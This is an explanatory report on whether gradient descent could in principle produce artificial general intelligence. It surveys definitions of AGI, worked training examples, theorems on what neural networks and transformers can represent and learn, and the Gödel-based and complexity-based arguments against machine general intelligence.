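# Whether gradient descent could in principle produce artificial general intelligence, and what would have to be shown to rule it out

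## What the claim says, and what denying it would require

Gradient descent is the procedure engineers use to train today's neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, machine translation and image recognition. It changes a network's internal numbers in small steps, each of which should slightly reduce the network's errors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Researchers disagree sharply about whether gradient descent could ever produce AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Weeks later Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated their case that AGI is mathematically impossible. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the same sentence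 to make several different claims.

### How gradient descent works

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in numbers that represent pixels or words. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear operation and passes the output to the next layer, until the last layer gives an answer. A large network can have a hundred billion weights. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that no engineer picks their values. At the start the weights are random and the answers are worthless.

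Training needs a measure of how wrong the answers are, and this is the loss. In its usual form, which Landgrebe and Smith also give, it is the average penalty over the training examples:

loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer for it, ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the network's output and that answer, and n is the number of examples. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats.

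A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show the arithmetic. Its output is w times its input. The only training example has input 2 and answer 6, so the ideal weight is 3, but training starts from w = 1. The output is then 2, which is 4 too low, and with a squared penalty the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so raising the weight would lower the loss. If each step subtracts 0.05 times the slope from the weight, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The next two steps also move the weight toward 3.

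| Step | Weight | Output | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 | −16.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 5.76 | −9.60 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

The steps get shorter as the slope flattens, and the weight approaches 3. Real training adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

Training also uses far more than one example, and averaging over all of them before every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates the slope from one example or a small batch. Suppose a second example pairs the input 1 with the answer 4. At w = 1 its slope is −6, the original example's is −16, and the true average is −11. SGD picks one of the two at random and uses its slope for the step. Each estimate is off, but the estimates are right on average, and with a large dataset each step takes far less computation.

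This procedure doesn't fix where the right answers come from. In imitation, they are what a person did, such as the move a chess player made or the sentence a translator wrote. In prediction, they are already in the data, as when the network guesses the next word of a text and the guess is compared with the actual word. Reinforcement learning doesn't need answers in advance. The network makes several attempts, a person or program scores them, and the gradient raises the probability of whatever scored well. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model r1 this way. Its engineers gave an earlier model hard problems and trained it to do more of what it had done when it got them right. He sees little fundamental difference between this and how programs learn the board game Go by playing against themselves. So showing that a machine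 can learn only so much by copying people would not show that gradient descent has the same limit.

### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can do work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The meaning has drifted since. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined Huang's announcement and a similar remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both about GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had just released. It found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in *Scientific American* that month, Musser reported that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential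 faculties. He also distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs, which the word tends to fuse. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (networks that learn by predicting text) were general but barely articulate.

Nobody can prove or refute a claim about AGI while the term is this loose. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that "human-level" does not pick out a mathematical property, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and because even a typical person is competent only over the range of tasks that human life contains. Proving that no network can have a property requires defining that property first. Without a definition, an enthusiast can call the latest system AGI, a sceptic can add a requirement, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

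Several groups have tried to define AGI in measurable terms. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divide it into ten domains drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, and score systems on each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%; newer models have since overtaken both. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system above the sample's median on all ten would match at least half of those people on each faculty.

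Even when the domains are agreed, whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how its scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues and replaces the plain average with one that penalises imbalance. A hypothetical system that scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth has a plain average of 81%, but its geometric mean, one of the stricter averages, is zero. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) uses tiers of evidence and concludes that it does. According to Johnson's report for the University of California, the paper finds that the best language models already pass both the conversational tier and the expert one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human intelligence is itself too specialised to be called "general". That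 may well be right, but we can still ask whether a machine could match the human range.

The vagueness of the term "AGI" is a bigger problem for those who deny the claim than for those who defend it. A machine that passed the strictest existing test would also satisfy the looser ones. But anyone who denies the claim has to rule out even the most modest system they would call AGI, so they have to say what that system is.

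### Three claims

"Gradient descent could produce AGI" can mean at least three things. The possibility claim is that some network trained by gradient descent could be an AGI, regardless of the resources needed to train it. The feasibility claim is that people could build such a network with time, data and computing power they could realistically obtain. The forecast is that today's language models will become an AGI with more of the same kind of development. The forecast implies feasibility, and feasibility implies possibility, but the reverse implications don't hold. Even if language models permanently stopped improving, the possibility and feasibility claims could still be true.

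The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same distinction. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* says it is unclear whether language models can do so, and that other approaches may succeed if they do not. It also mentions a supposed limit that models have since overcome. People used to object that a language model thinks in a single pass and cannot carry out a long chain of reasoning, but models now write out long chains and then review and extend them.

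The possibility claim is that some combination of network, training signal and finite amount of computing would produce an AGI. To deny it is to claim that no such combination would, including those with architectures nobody has thought of, signals nobody has tried and sizes nobody could afford. A sceptic who shows that one design fails has ruled out only one of endlessly many possibilities.

Few people assert the universal denial outright. *For the Record* (2023), an anonymous forum post from early that year, comes close. It predicts that deep learning will not be sufficient for superintelligence, and it counts future designs as deep learning if they have millions of randomly initialised weights in largely uniform layers and a simple rule for updating them. To avoid disputes over definitions, it sets the bar for superintelligence at feats like enclosing a star to collect its energy. One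 reply asked for probabilities and for how much of the system could be something other than deep learning. Another held that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning, which makes the term so broad that the denial cannot be true. In this report, a gradient-trained network is one whose weights come mainly from gradient descent, even if it is connected to a calculator or a search engine.

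The possibility claim also needs a restriction to keep it from being trivially true. If some set of weights amounts to an AGI, then squared distance from those weights is a legitimate loss, and gradient descent on it would lead directly to them. The claim has content only if the training signal is one that people could compute without already having the AGI, such as text, recordings, games, experiments or scores.

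### Four barriers

A universal denial can be justified without checking every case. We know that no hot-air balloon will reach the moon, because every balloon rises only while it is lighter than the air it displaces, and the air runs out before the moon. Gradient descent could similarly be ruled out as a route to general intelligence by a property that all gradient-trained networks share and that excludes general intelligence. Such a property could lie in four places, and the toy network can illustrate each of them.

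**Representation.** The one-weight network cannot fit both examples above (2 gives 6, 1 gives 4), because the first requires a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 4. This rules out infinitely many weights at once. A proof of the barrier would do the same for AGI by naming an ability that any AGI must have and showing that no setting of the weights, in a network of any size, provides it. Failures of small networks prove little, because a larger network may succeed. Adding a second weight, b, to the output lets the network fit both examples, with w = 2 and b = 2. Landgrebe and Smith base their case on other grounds, because they accept, from theorems about the range of functions that networks can approximate, that representational capacity "is not the bottleneck".

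**Search.** Good weights may exist, but training may never reach them. Many real networks contain units that output zero whenever their sum is negative. If the one-weight network has such a unit and starts at w = −1, the input 2 gives a sum of −2 and an output of 0. The output stays 0 when the weight changes slightly, so the slope is zero and training never moves the weight, although w = 3 would be perfect. If the network starts at w = 1 instead, training works as in the table. One bad starting point therefore falls far short of proving this barrier. A proof would have to show that training gets stuck from every practicable starting point, for every network that could represent general intelligence, and under every variant of the procedure.

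**Training signal.** If the network with two weights is trained only on the example that 2 goes with 6, infinitely many pairs of weights fit, including w = 3 and b = 0, w = 0 and b = 6, and the correct w = 2 and b = 2. Gradient descent starting from zero settles on w = 2.4 and b = 1.2, which gives 3.6 for the input 1 instead of the correct 4. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, determined this answer because the data did not. Proving that the training signal is a barrier would require showing that every signal people could obtain leaves some essential ability undetermined, and that no inductive bias fills the gap.

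A low loss on past examples guarantees good performance later only if later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never supply a fixed distribution, which they call being non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, one long history has the same averages as a snapshot across many histories. They borrow a counterexample from economics, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance each round. Averaged over many players, wealth grows 5% a round, but a single player who keeps going typically loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence generates, and that a model fitted to the sample is not guaranteed to perform well on later cases.

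The premise that training is not guaranteed to work is sound, but it does not show that training will fail. Landgrebe and Smith's own example of a gamble also weakens their argument. Wealth in it is non-ergodic, yet anyone who watches enough rounds can learn the two multipliers and their odds, and everything else follows from these. They warn that so simple a case does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but they would then have to show that nothing stable underlies human thought in the way that the multipliers underlie the gamble. Although they speak of mathematical impossibility, they claim that people cannot obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a brain's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable if these were known.

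The toy network needs 17 steps to bring its output within a thousandth of the right answer. If the number of steps for a harder problem grew as the cube of its size, a problem of size 100 would take a million steps, which is easily feasible. If the number doubled with each unit of size, the same problem would take about 10³⁰. A problem is intractable if the resources it needs grow faster than any polynomial in its size, as they do in the second case. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. A successful proof would refute the feasibility claim and the forecast, but not the possibility claim. They recognise this when they describe such a problem as possible in principle but provably infeasible.

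### Arguments that prove too much

A quick way to catch many bad arguments that gradient descent cannot produce AGI is to check whether they would also rule out something that exists, such as the human brain, or a task that networks have already learned. An argument that does so contains an error, even if nobody can yet say where.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the test to the remark that AIs are "just math". It replies that people are "just biochemistry" in the same sense. If describing the parts in simple terms ruled out intelligence in the whole, it would rule out human intelligence too. Guerzhoy (2024) applies the test more technically in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He observes that the intractability proof of van Rooij and colleagues would work unchanged if human behaviour were replaced by labelling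 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which networks succeeded long ago, or even by telling bright pictures from dark ones.

The argument from changing distributions also has trouble with the human case. People learn from the past and act in a world that has changed since, so if that were enough to make general competence unlearnable, people couldn't have learned it either. Landgrebe and Smith can answer, as they believe, that a brain is not a model fitted to data and that human intelligence needs the whole organism. But their argument then depends on the difference between organism and model, which needs its own proof.

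The test has limits. Nobody has shown that brains learn by gradient descent, so a barrier specific to gradient descent could stop networks without stopping brains. An argument for such a barrier can be fairly tested only against tasks that networks have already learned, and a sceptic may reply that those tasks are too easy. The test can also defeat an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Guerzhoy says explicitly that he has not proved the opposite of what van Rooij and colleagues claim, and that a better proof of their claim might exist. Such a proof would need to define "human-like" precisely, give an account of the structure in human behaviour, and allow for inductive bias.

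### Who owes the proof

Carlini, a machine learning and computer security researcher, is a useful guide to the dispute because he has been on both sides of it. Until about 2021 he thought language models were toys, and it seemed obvious to him that training a model to predict the next word would never produce more than a few paragraphs of coherent text. In March 2025, a week before he joined the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that he had been wrong and tried to work out which sceptical claims can be justified.

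Carlini starts from an analogy that sceptics like. Towers get you closer to the moon, and balloons closer still, but neither will get you there, and perhaps language models are a kind of balloon. He replies that physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail, and no one has such a law for language models. Instead, people draw a line that models supposedly cannot cross, and when a model crosses it they draw another. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit now to a specific line whose crossing would change their mind. Chen, Belkin and colleagues are harsher, and regard "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" as dogma. Carlini's demand is fair, and it applies equally to enthusiasts who weaken the definition of AGI until the newest model meets it.

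However, Carlini's reply does not rule out a law that nobody has been able to state. Perpetual-motion machines were impossible for centuries before anyone could formulate the principle that forbids them. Carlini himself still believes that some fundamental obstacle will stop language models from improving exponentially, though he admits to having "no earthly idea" what it will be.

Conversely, Carlini argues that someone who claims it is possible to build a magic box that does everything a person can do, only better, has the burden of showing it, and that "you can't prove that it's impossible" is no defence. But he also wonders whether, once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, the person who expects it to break within the next three has to explain why. He concludes only that everyone should have wide margins of error.

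Failing to refute the claim that gradient descent could produce AGI does not establish it, and the same is true of the claim that it could not. Anyone who asserts either claim has to argue for it, while someone who asserts neither does not. But the denial is much harder to establish, because one case is enough to show that AGI by gradient descent is possible, while ruling it out requires a reason that covers every network and training signal.

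When the question is whether artificial general intelligence is feasible, rather than possible in principle, the burden of proof shifts to its promoters. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who said that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Anyone who wants others to invest in a machine, or to reorganise their lives around it, has to explain where the data and computing will come from and why they would be enough. Refuting a proof of intractability doesn't explain either. Anyone who says the machine would need more data or computing than can be obtained should give an estimate, but doesn't have to prove a theorem.

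The forecast about language models is the strongest claim, because it specifies both one family of systems and a course of events. Trends like Carlini's are evidence for it, though never proof, and a critic can seriously weaken it by naming one ability that these systems lack and that more training of the same kind does not bring. Most prominent critics of language models dispute this forecast. They can be entirely right about it without having argued against gradient descent itself.

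## Theorems about what neural networks can represent

The first of the four barriers is representation. Training could not produce general intelligence if no network could embody it. Mathematicians have studied for decades what networks can represent, and their results are mostly evidence against this barrier. They have found limits, but these apply to particular designs.

### Universal approximation

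In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar theorem the same year, covering more kinds of unit and function. Cybenko's networks have the form

f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here x is the list of inputs, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights of unit j. For any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network of this form with finitely many units stays within that margin of the function over the whole range.

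The case of one input shows why. A unit with a very large weight acts almost like a switch, giving 0 below some point and 1 above it. Subtracting one switch from another that turns on at a lower input leaves a block between the two points, and the weights aⱼ set its height. Enough narrow blocks can approximate any continuous curve, like the bars of a bar chart. If the input runs from 0 to 1 and the curve's slope stays between −1 and 1, ten blocks keep the error within about 0.05.

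The theorems do not show that training would find the right weights, and they put no useful limit on how many units a network might need. A grid with ten divisions for each of 100 inputs has 10¹⁰⁰ cells, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

Other theorems put upper bounds on how large a network needs to be. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, cite proofs that a network of size on the order of T² can represent any yes-or-no function that a computer can work out in T steps. A function that takes a million steps therefore needs a network of size on the order of 10¹² at most. So anyone who claims that no network of reasonable size can represent some ability also has to claim that no reasonably fast program has it.

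### Networks that can run any program

The networks above map a fixed number of inputs to an answer. A recurrent network also feeds its output back in at the next step, so it can carry information from one step to the next. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such networks can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Every algorithm can run on some Turing machine. A recurrent network of 886 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs whatever program is written on its tape.

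Siegelmann and Sontag stored a Turing machine's tape as two numbers. They split the tape at the point where the machine is reading and wrote each half as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. For example, the symbols 1, 0 become 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. A few of the network's units can put another 0 in front by dividing this number by 4 and adding 1/4, which gives 0.453125.

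The trick needs unlimited precision, because every extra symbol takes up two more binary digits. An ordinary 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, so it would hold about 26 symbols, and slight noise would erase the far end of the tape. The simulation may also need unlimited time. These idealisations matter less than they seem to, since laptops and brains don't have unlimited memory either. The theorem shows that networks of weighted sums and simple non-linear units can, in principle, run any algorithm.

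### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, which have a stricter limit. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer updates all the tokens in parallel, using attention, a weighted average of information from other positions. This makes training fast. But the number of layers is fixed, so a transformer that answers immediately can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the text is.

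Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Under that assumption, everything the transformer does can also be done by a circuit of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least k of its inputs are on. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length, but the depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays constant. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve.

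*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the bound holds even at numerical precision far beyond anything practical. If the precision stays fixed as inputs grow, transformers fall into an even smaller class, AC⁰, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Circuits in AC⁰ cannot tell whether most of their inputs are on.

The TC⁰ bound is compatible with universal approximation. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites a proof that transformers can also approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, but universal approximation allows a different network for each function and margin of error. The TC⁰ bound applies to a single design that has to handle longer and longer inputs without getting deeper.

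### Five objects, shuffled many times

The standard example of a task beyond this limit is keeping track of five objects while someone keeps swapping them. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that following moves in chess, variables in a computer program or possessions in a story can involve the same problem. Here is a short run, starting from the order A B C D E:

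| Step | Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | Swap places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | Swap places 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 4 | Swap places 1 and 5 | A D E B C |

Each step is easy for a model that writes down the right-hand column as it goes, because it needs only the latest order and the next instruction. Five objects have 120 possible orders and there are ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. A longer series doesn't make any step harder.

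A model that answers in one pass has to work out the final order from the whole list of instructions within a fixed number of layers. It could merge instructions 1 and 2 into a single shuffle, merge 3 and 4 at the same time, and then merge the results, halving the list in each round. A thousand instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list will need more rounds than the model's layers can perform.

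Some tasks have a shortcut. To find out whether a light is on after a thousand presses of its switch, you only need to count the presses, which a threshold circuit can do in a few layers. Tracking objects through a series of shuffles is different because the order of the shuffles matters. Shuffles of four objects still break down into simpler parts that shallow circuits can handle, but shuffles of five objects don't. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that includes following any machine with a finite number of states. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that any other state-tracking task in this family can therefore be converted into one about shuffles.

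Even so, nobody has proved that shallow circuits cannot do it, because the conclusion rests on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Most specialists believe this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The bound also concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may do well on all the inputs it ever receives.

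Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a network can track the state of a finite machine even if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. By their construction, 32 layers are enough for 107 symbols, and 80 layers of the same basic design are enough for about 440,000.

A recurrent network avoids the problem. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a simple recurrent network with one layer learned to compose long series of shuffles, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. So the limit does not apply to all networks trained by gradient descent. It might still apply to the ones people can afford to train at huge scale, since that relies on parallelism. In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff.

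### Writing down the intermediate steps

Their theorem explicitly excluded a transformer that reads its own earlier output, as it does when it writes a chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so each token allows another full pass through the layers. Training can still be parallel when the data already contains the worked steps, because the model can process them all at once.

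How much this adds depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared three rates of growth:

| Growth in the number of written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| With the logarithm of the input's length | Little more than in one pass |
| In proportion to the input's length | Follow any finite-state machine, including the five-object shuffles |
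| As a polynomial in the input's length | Solve exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine and write one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it reconstructs the part it needs from these tokens. It adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, uses attention to find the last step at which the machine was there, and copies the symbol written at that step.

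In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result for transformers that compute with numbers of fixed precision. They showed that T written steps are enough to compute whatever a circuit of T gates can. They also trained transformers on the shuffling task and two other serial tasks. A shallow network succeeded when it wrote out its steps, but models that didn't write steps failed unless they were very deep.

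P includes most of the problems that everyday algorithms solve. Harder problems exist, but nobody has shown that people can reliably solve large cases of them, so they are poor candidates for tasks that an AGI must do and a network cannot.

A transformer can also add steps without writing anything, by passing its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. This design is called a looped transformer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

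### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many of these proofs assume that attention picks out exactly the right position and that numerical precision grows with the length of the text. Real models blend positions together and round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) proved that transformers with ordinary attention and heavy rounding can still simulate Turing machines, if the transformers' depth and width grow with the logarithm of the Turing machine's running time. A common 16-bit format is precise enough for their construction up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

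They also studied models that periodically replace their notes with a summary and continue from that alone. How much text such a model has to keep in view then depends on how much memory the computation needs, not on how long it runs. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic trial and error. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their notes failed once the notes grew too long. Making these note-keeping models larger helped, but doubling their numerical precision to 32 bits made almost no difference.

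Two recent results seem to conflict on whether one fixed transformer can run any program on any input. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that it can, provided that its context window grows with the memory the task requires. A single network of this kind could run any program described in its prompt. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed transformer with finite precision cannot even evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, with or without a chain of thought.

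The two theorems are about different machines. The 2025 proof treats the visible text as a queue. In the 2026 paper the network attends to the entire text, however long it gets, and marks positions with a widely used scheme whose rounded values eventually repeat, so that distant places become indistinguishable. Qiao and colleagues found that unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a text of n tokens, changing one token before the last alters the output of a network with L layers by at most

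C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C is a constant that depends on the network. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so one changed digit in a long enough sum hardly affects the next token, even if it changes the right answer.

The same paper proves that the limit disappears when a finite-precision transformer works in a loop with an external memory and a few simple tools. Similarly, nobody can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers in their head, but any patient person can do it with enough paper. If general intelligence requires only what a person can do with a notebook, the limit on the network alone is no obstacle.

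### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

All these theorems compare networks with computers, so they don't show whether any computer could be generally intelligent. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected dozens of limits on what AI systems can prove, predict or guarantee, but they assumed that intelligent behaviour is computable. The argument that neural networks cannot represent general intelligence holds only if intelligent behaviour is not computable.

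The best-known argument that gradient descent could not produce artificial general intelligence starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent system F of axioms and mechanical rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which would contradict G. Since F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is true.

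The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. In his argument, the mathematical output of any machine corresponds to some system F. The machine cannot prove its own G, but a human mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician is not that machine or any other. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

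Most logicians reject this argument, for a reason Hilary Putnam gave in 1960. The mathematician has shown only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that conditional as well. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this for a system complicated enough to describe a human mathematician's reasoning. People are not reliable judges of consistency even in simpler cases. Gottlob Frege, for example, built a theory of arithmetic on axioms that Bertrand Russell found to be contradictory.

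C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. It would be odd to conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. Another standard reply is that a machine's output need not be limited to theorems. A neural network follows exact rules when it multiplies its weights, but its output about mathematics can include guesses, mistakes and corrections, as a person's remarks do.

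For their argument to work, Lucas and Penrose would have to show that human mathematical reasoning is consistent, at least when idealised, and that people can recognise the consistency of whatever system might describe them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) use related theorems to argue that finding proofs will remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people.

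Penrose also accepts that if minds do something no computer can do, brains must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate them, though often very slowly. Penrose looks to a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. They would have to show that the process exists, that it lasts long enough in a warm brain to affect how neurons fire, and that thinking depends on it, which no experiment has done.

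Even if the argument from Gödel's theorem were entirely correct, it might not rule out AGI as most people define it. Few people ever consider a Gödel sentence, and a machine without the special insight that the argument attributes to humans could still match them at nearly everything else.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the complexity of the brain and body rather than from logic. They describe a human being as a complex system through which energy constantly flows, whose parts and interactions change, and whose behaviour depends on a context that nobody can fully specify. In their view, mathematics can never describe such systems well enough to predict or reproduce what they do. They conclude that no computer can have human-like intelligence, because computers can only run mathematical models.

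Their premise about prediction is plausible, since probably no one will ever write equations that forecast what a particular person will say next Tuesday. But a machine can be intelligent without making such forecasts. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, yet their models can generate realistic weather, with fronts and storms that behave like real ones. People can't predict each other in detail either, but they can still hold conversations and learn each other's jobs.

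Landgrebe and Smith could reply that weather models work because physicists know the equations for air and water, whereas nobody has the equations for a mind. That is a fair distinction, but gradient descent doesn't need anyone to write those equations down. It needs a network flexible enough for the task, and data that lead training to suitable weights. Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that networks lack flexibility, but they deny that anyone can adequately sample what human intelligence produces. So whether they are right depends largely on what networks can learn from imperfect data.

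Landgrebe and Smith's argument and the one from Gödel don't depend on anything specific to gradient descent or neural networks. If either were sound, it would also rule out general intelligence in a hand-written program, a program produced by simulated evolution and a digital copy of a brain. Penrose's version of the Gödel argument would still allow a machine built from whatever non-computable physics he thinks brains use. To rule out all these digital systems, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that general competence, and not just predicting a particular person, requires a mathematical model that nobody can obtain.

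## Theorems about what gradient descent can find

Even if some setting of a network's weights would amount to general intelligence, training might never reach it. Theorists have proved that gradient descent fails on some problems that other methods solve easily. They have also proved that, from a suitable starting point, gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient method can learn. These results are compatible, and their implications for AGI depend on the conditions under which they hold.

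### Training in the worst case

In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that training even a tiny network is NP-hard. A fast method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, including ones in timetabling, packing and route planning. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), finding the weights with the lowest training error is NP-hard with only two hidden units (units between input and output), even if a network of the same shape labelled the data, which guarantees that perfect weights exist.

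This result concerns only the worst case, so a method could still succeed on nearly every data set people care about. It also fixes the size of the network, whereas engineers can use one with many more weights than there are examples. As Abbe and colleagues note, most of the settings that fit the training data perfectly in such a network give terrible answers on new examples, but the inductive bias of gradient descent may favour ones that generalise well. The difficulty of finding the lowest possible error is therefore weak evidence about what training will learn.

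Cryptography provides a firmer limit. Networks of reasonable size can represent ciphers, because computers can run them quickly. But if secure ciphers exist, nobody without the key can reconstruct them from examples of their output in a reasonable time, so gradient descent can't find the weights that represent them from those examples in that time either. This is no obstacle to AGI, because people can't learn these ciphers from examples either.

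### Gradient descent as a universal learner

Abbe and Sandon proved that, in one sense, gradient descent can learn anything that another efficient method can. If some algorithm can learn a family of yes-or-no functions in polynomial time from random examples, then there is a network of polynomial size that stochastic gradient descent, using one example per step, can train to almost the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. The starting weights do not depend on which function in the family is the target, and the result still holds with small random errors in the gradients. They conclude that "negative results about deep learning cannot be obtained without further constraints".

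The proof works by constructing the network. Any algorithm that learns from examples updates its memory after each one and later uses that memory to answer new questions. Part of the network is a circuit that computes what to store and what to answer. The circuit's units always receive inputs so large that they fall on a flat stretch of the activation function, where the slope is zero, so training never changes the circuit.

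The other part is the memory, which stores each bit as the sign of a weight. The circuit can open or close the paths from that weight to the output. While they are closed, the slope is zero, so the bit doesn't change. If the circuit opens a path and the network then answers wrongly, one step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by −1, which flips the bit.

But when the network answers correctly, the loss is at its minimum and every slope is zero, so the memory can't change. The network would then learn only from examples it got wrong. Abbe and Sandon solve this by having the network answer at random until it has learned enough. Each example then has an even chance of updating the memory, so training takes about twice as many examples as the original algorithm.

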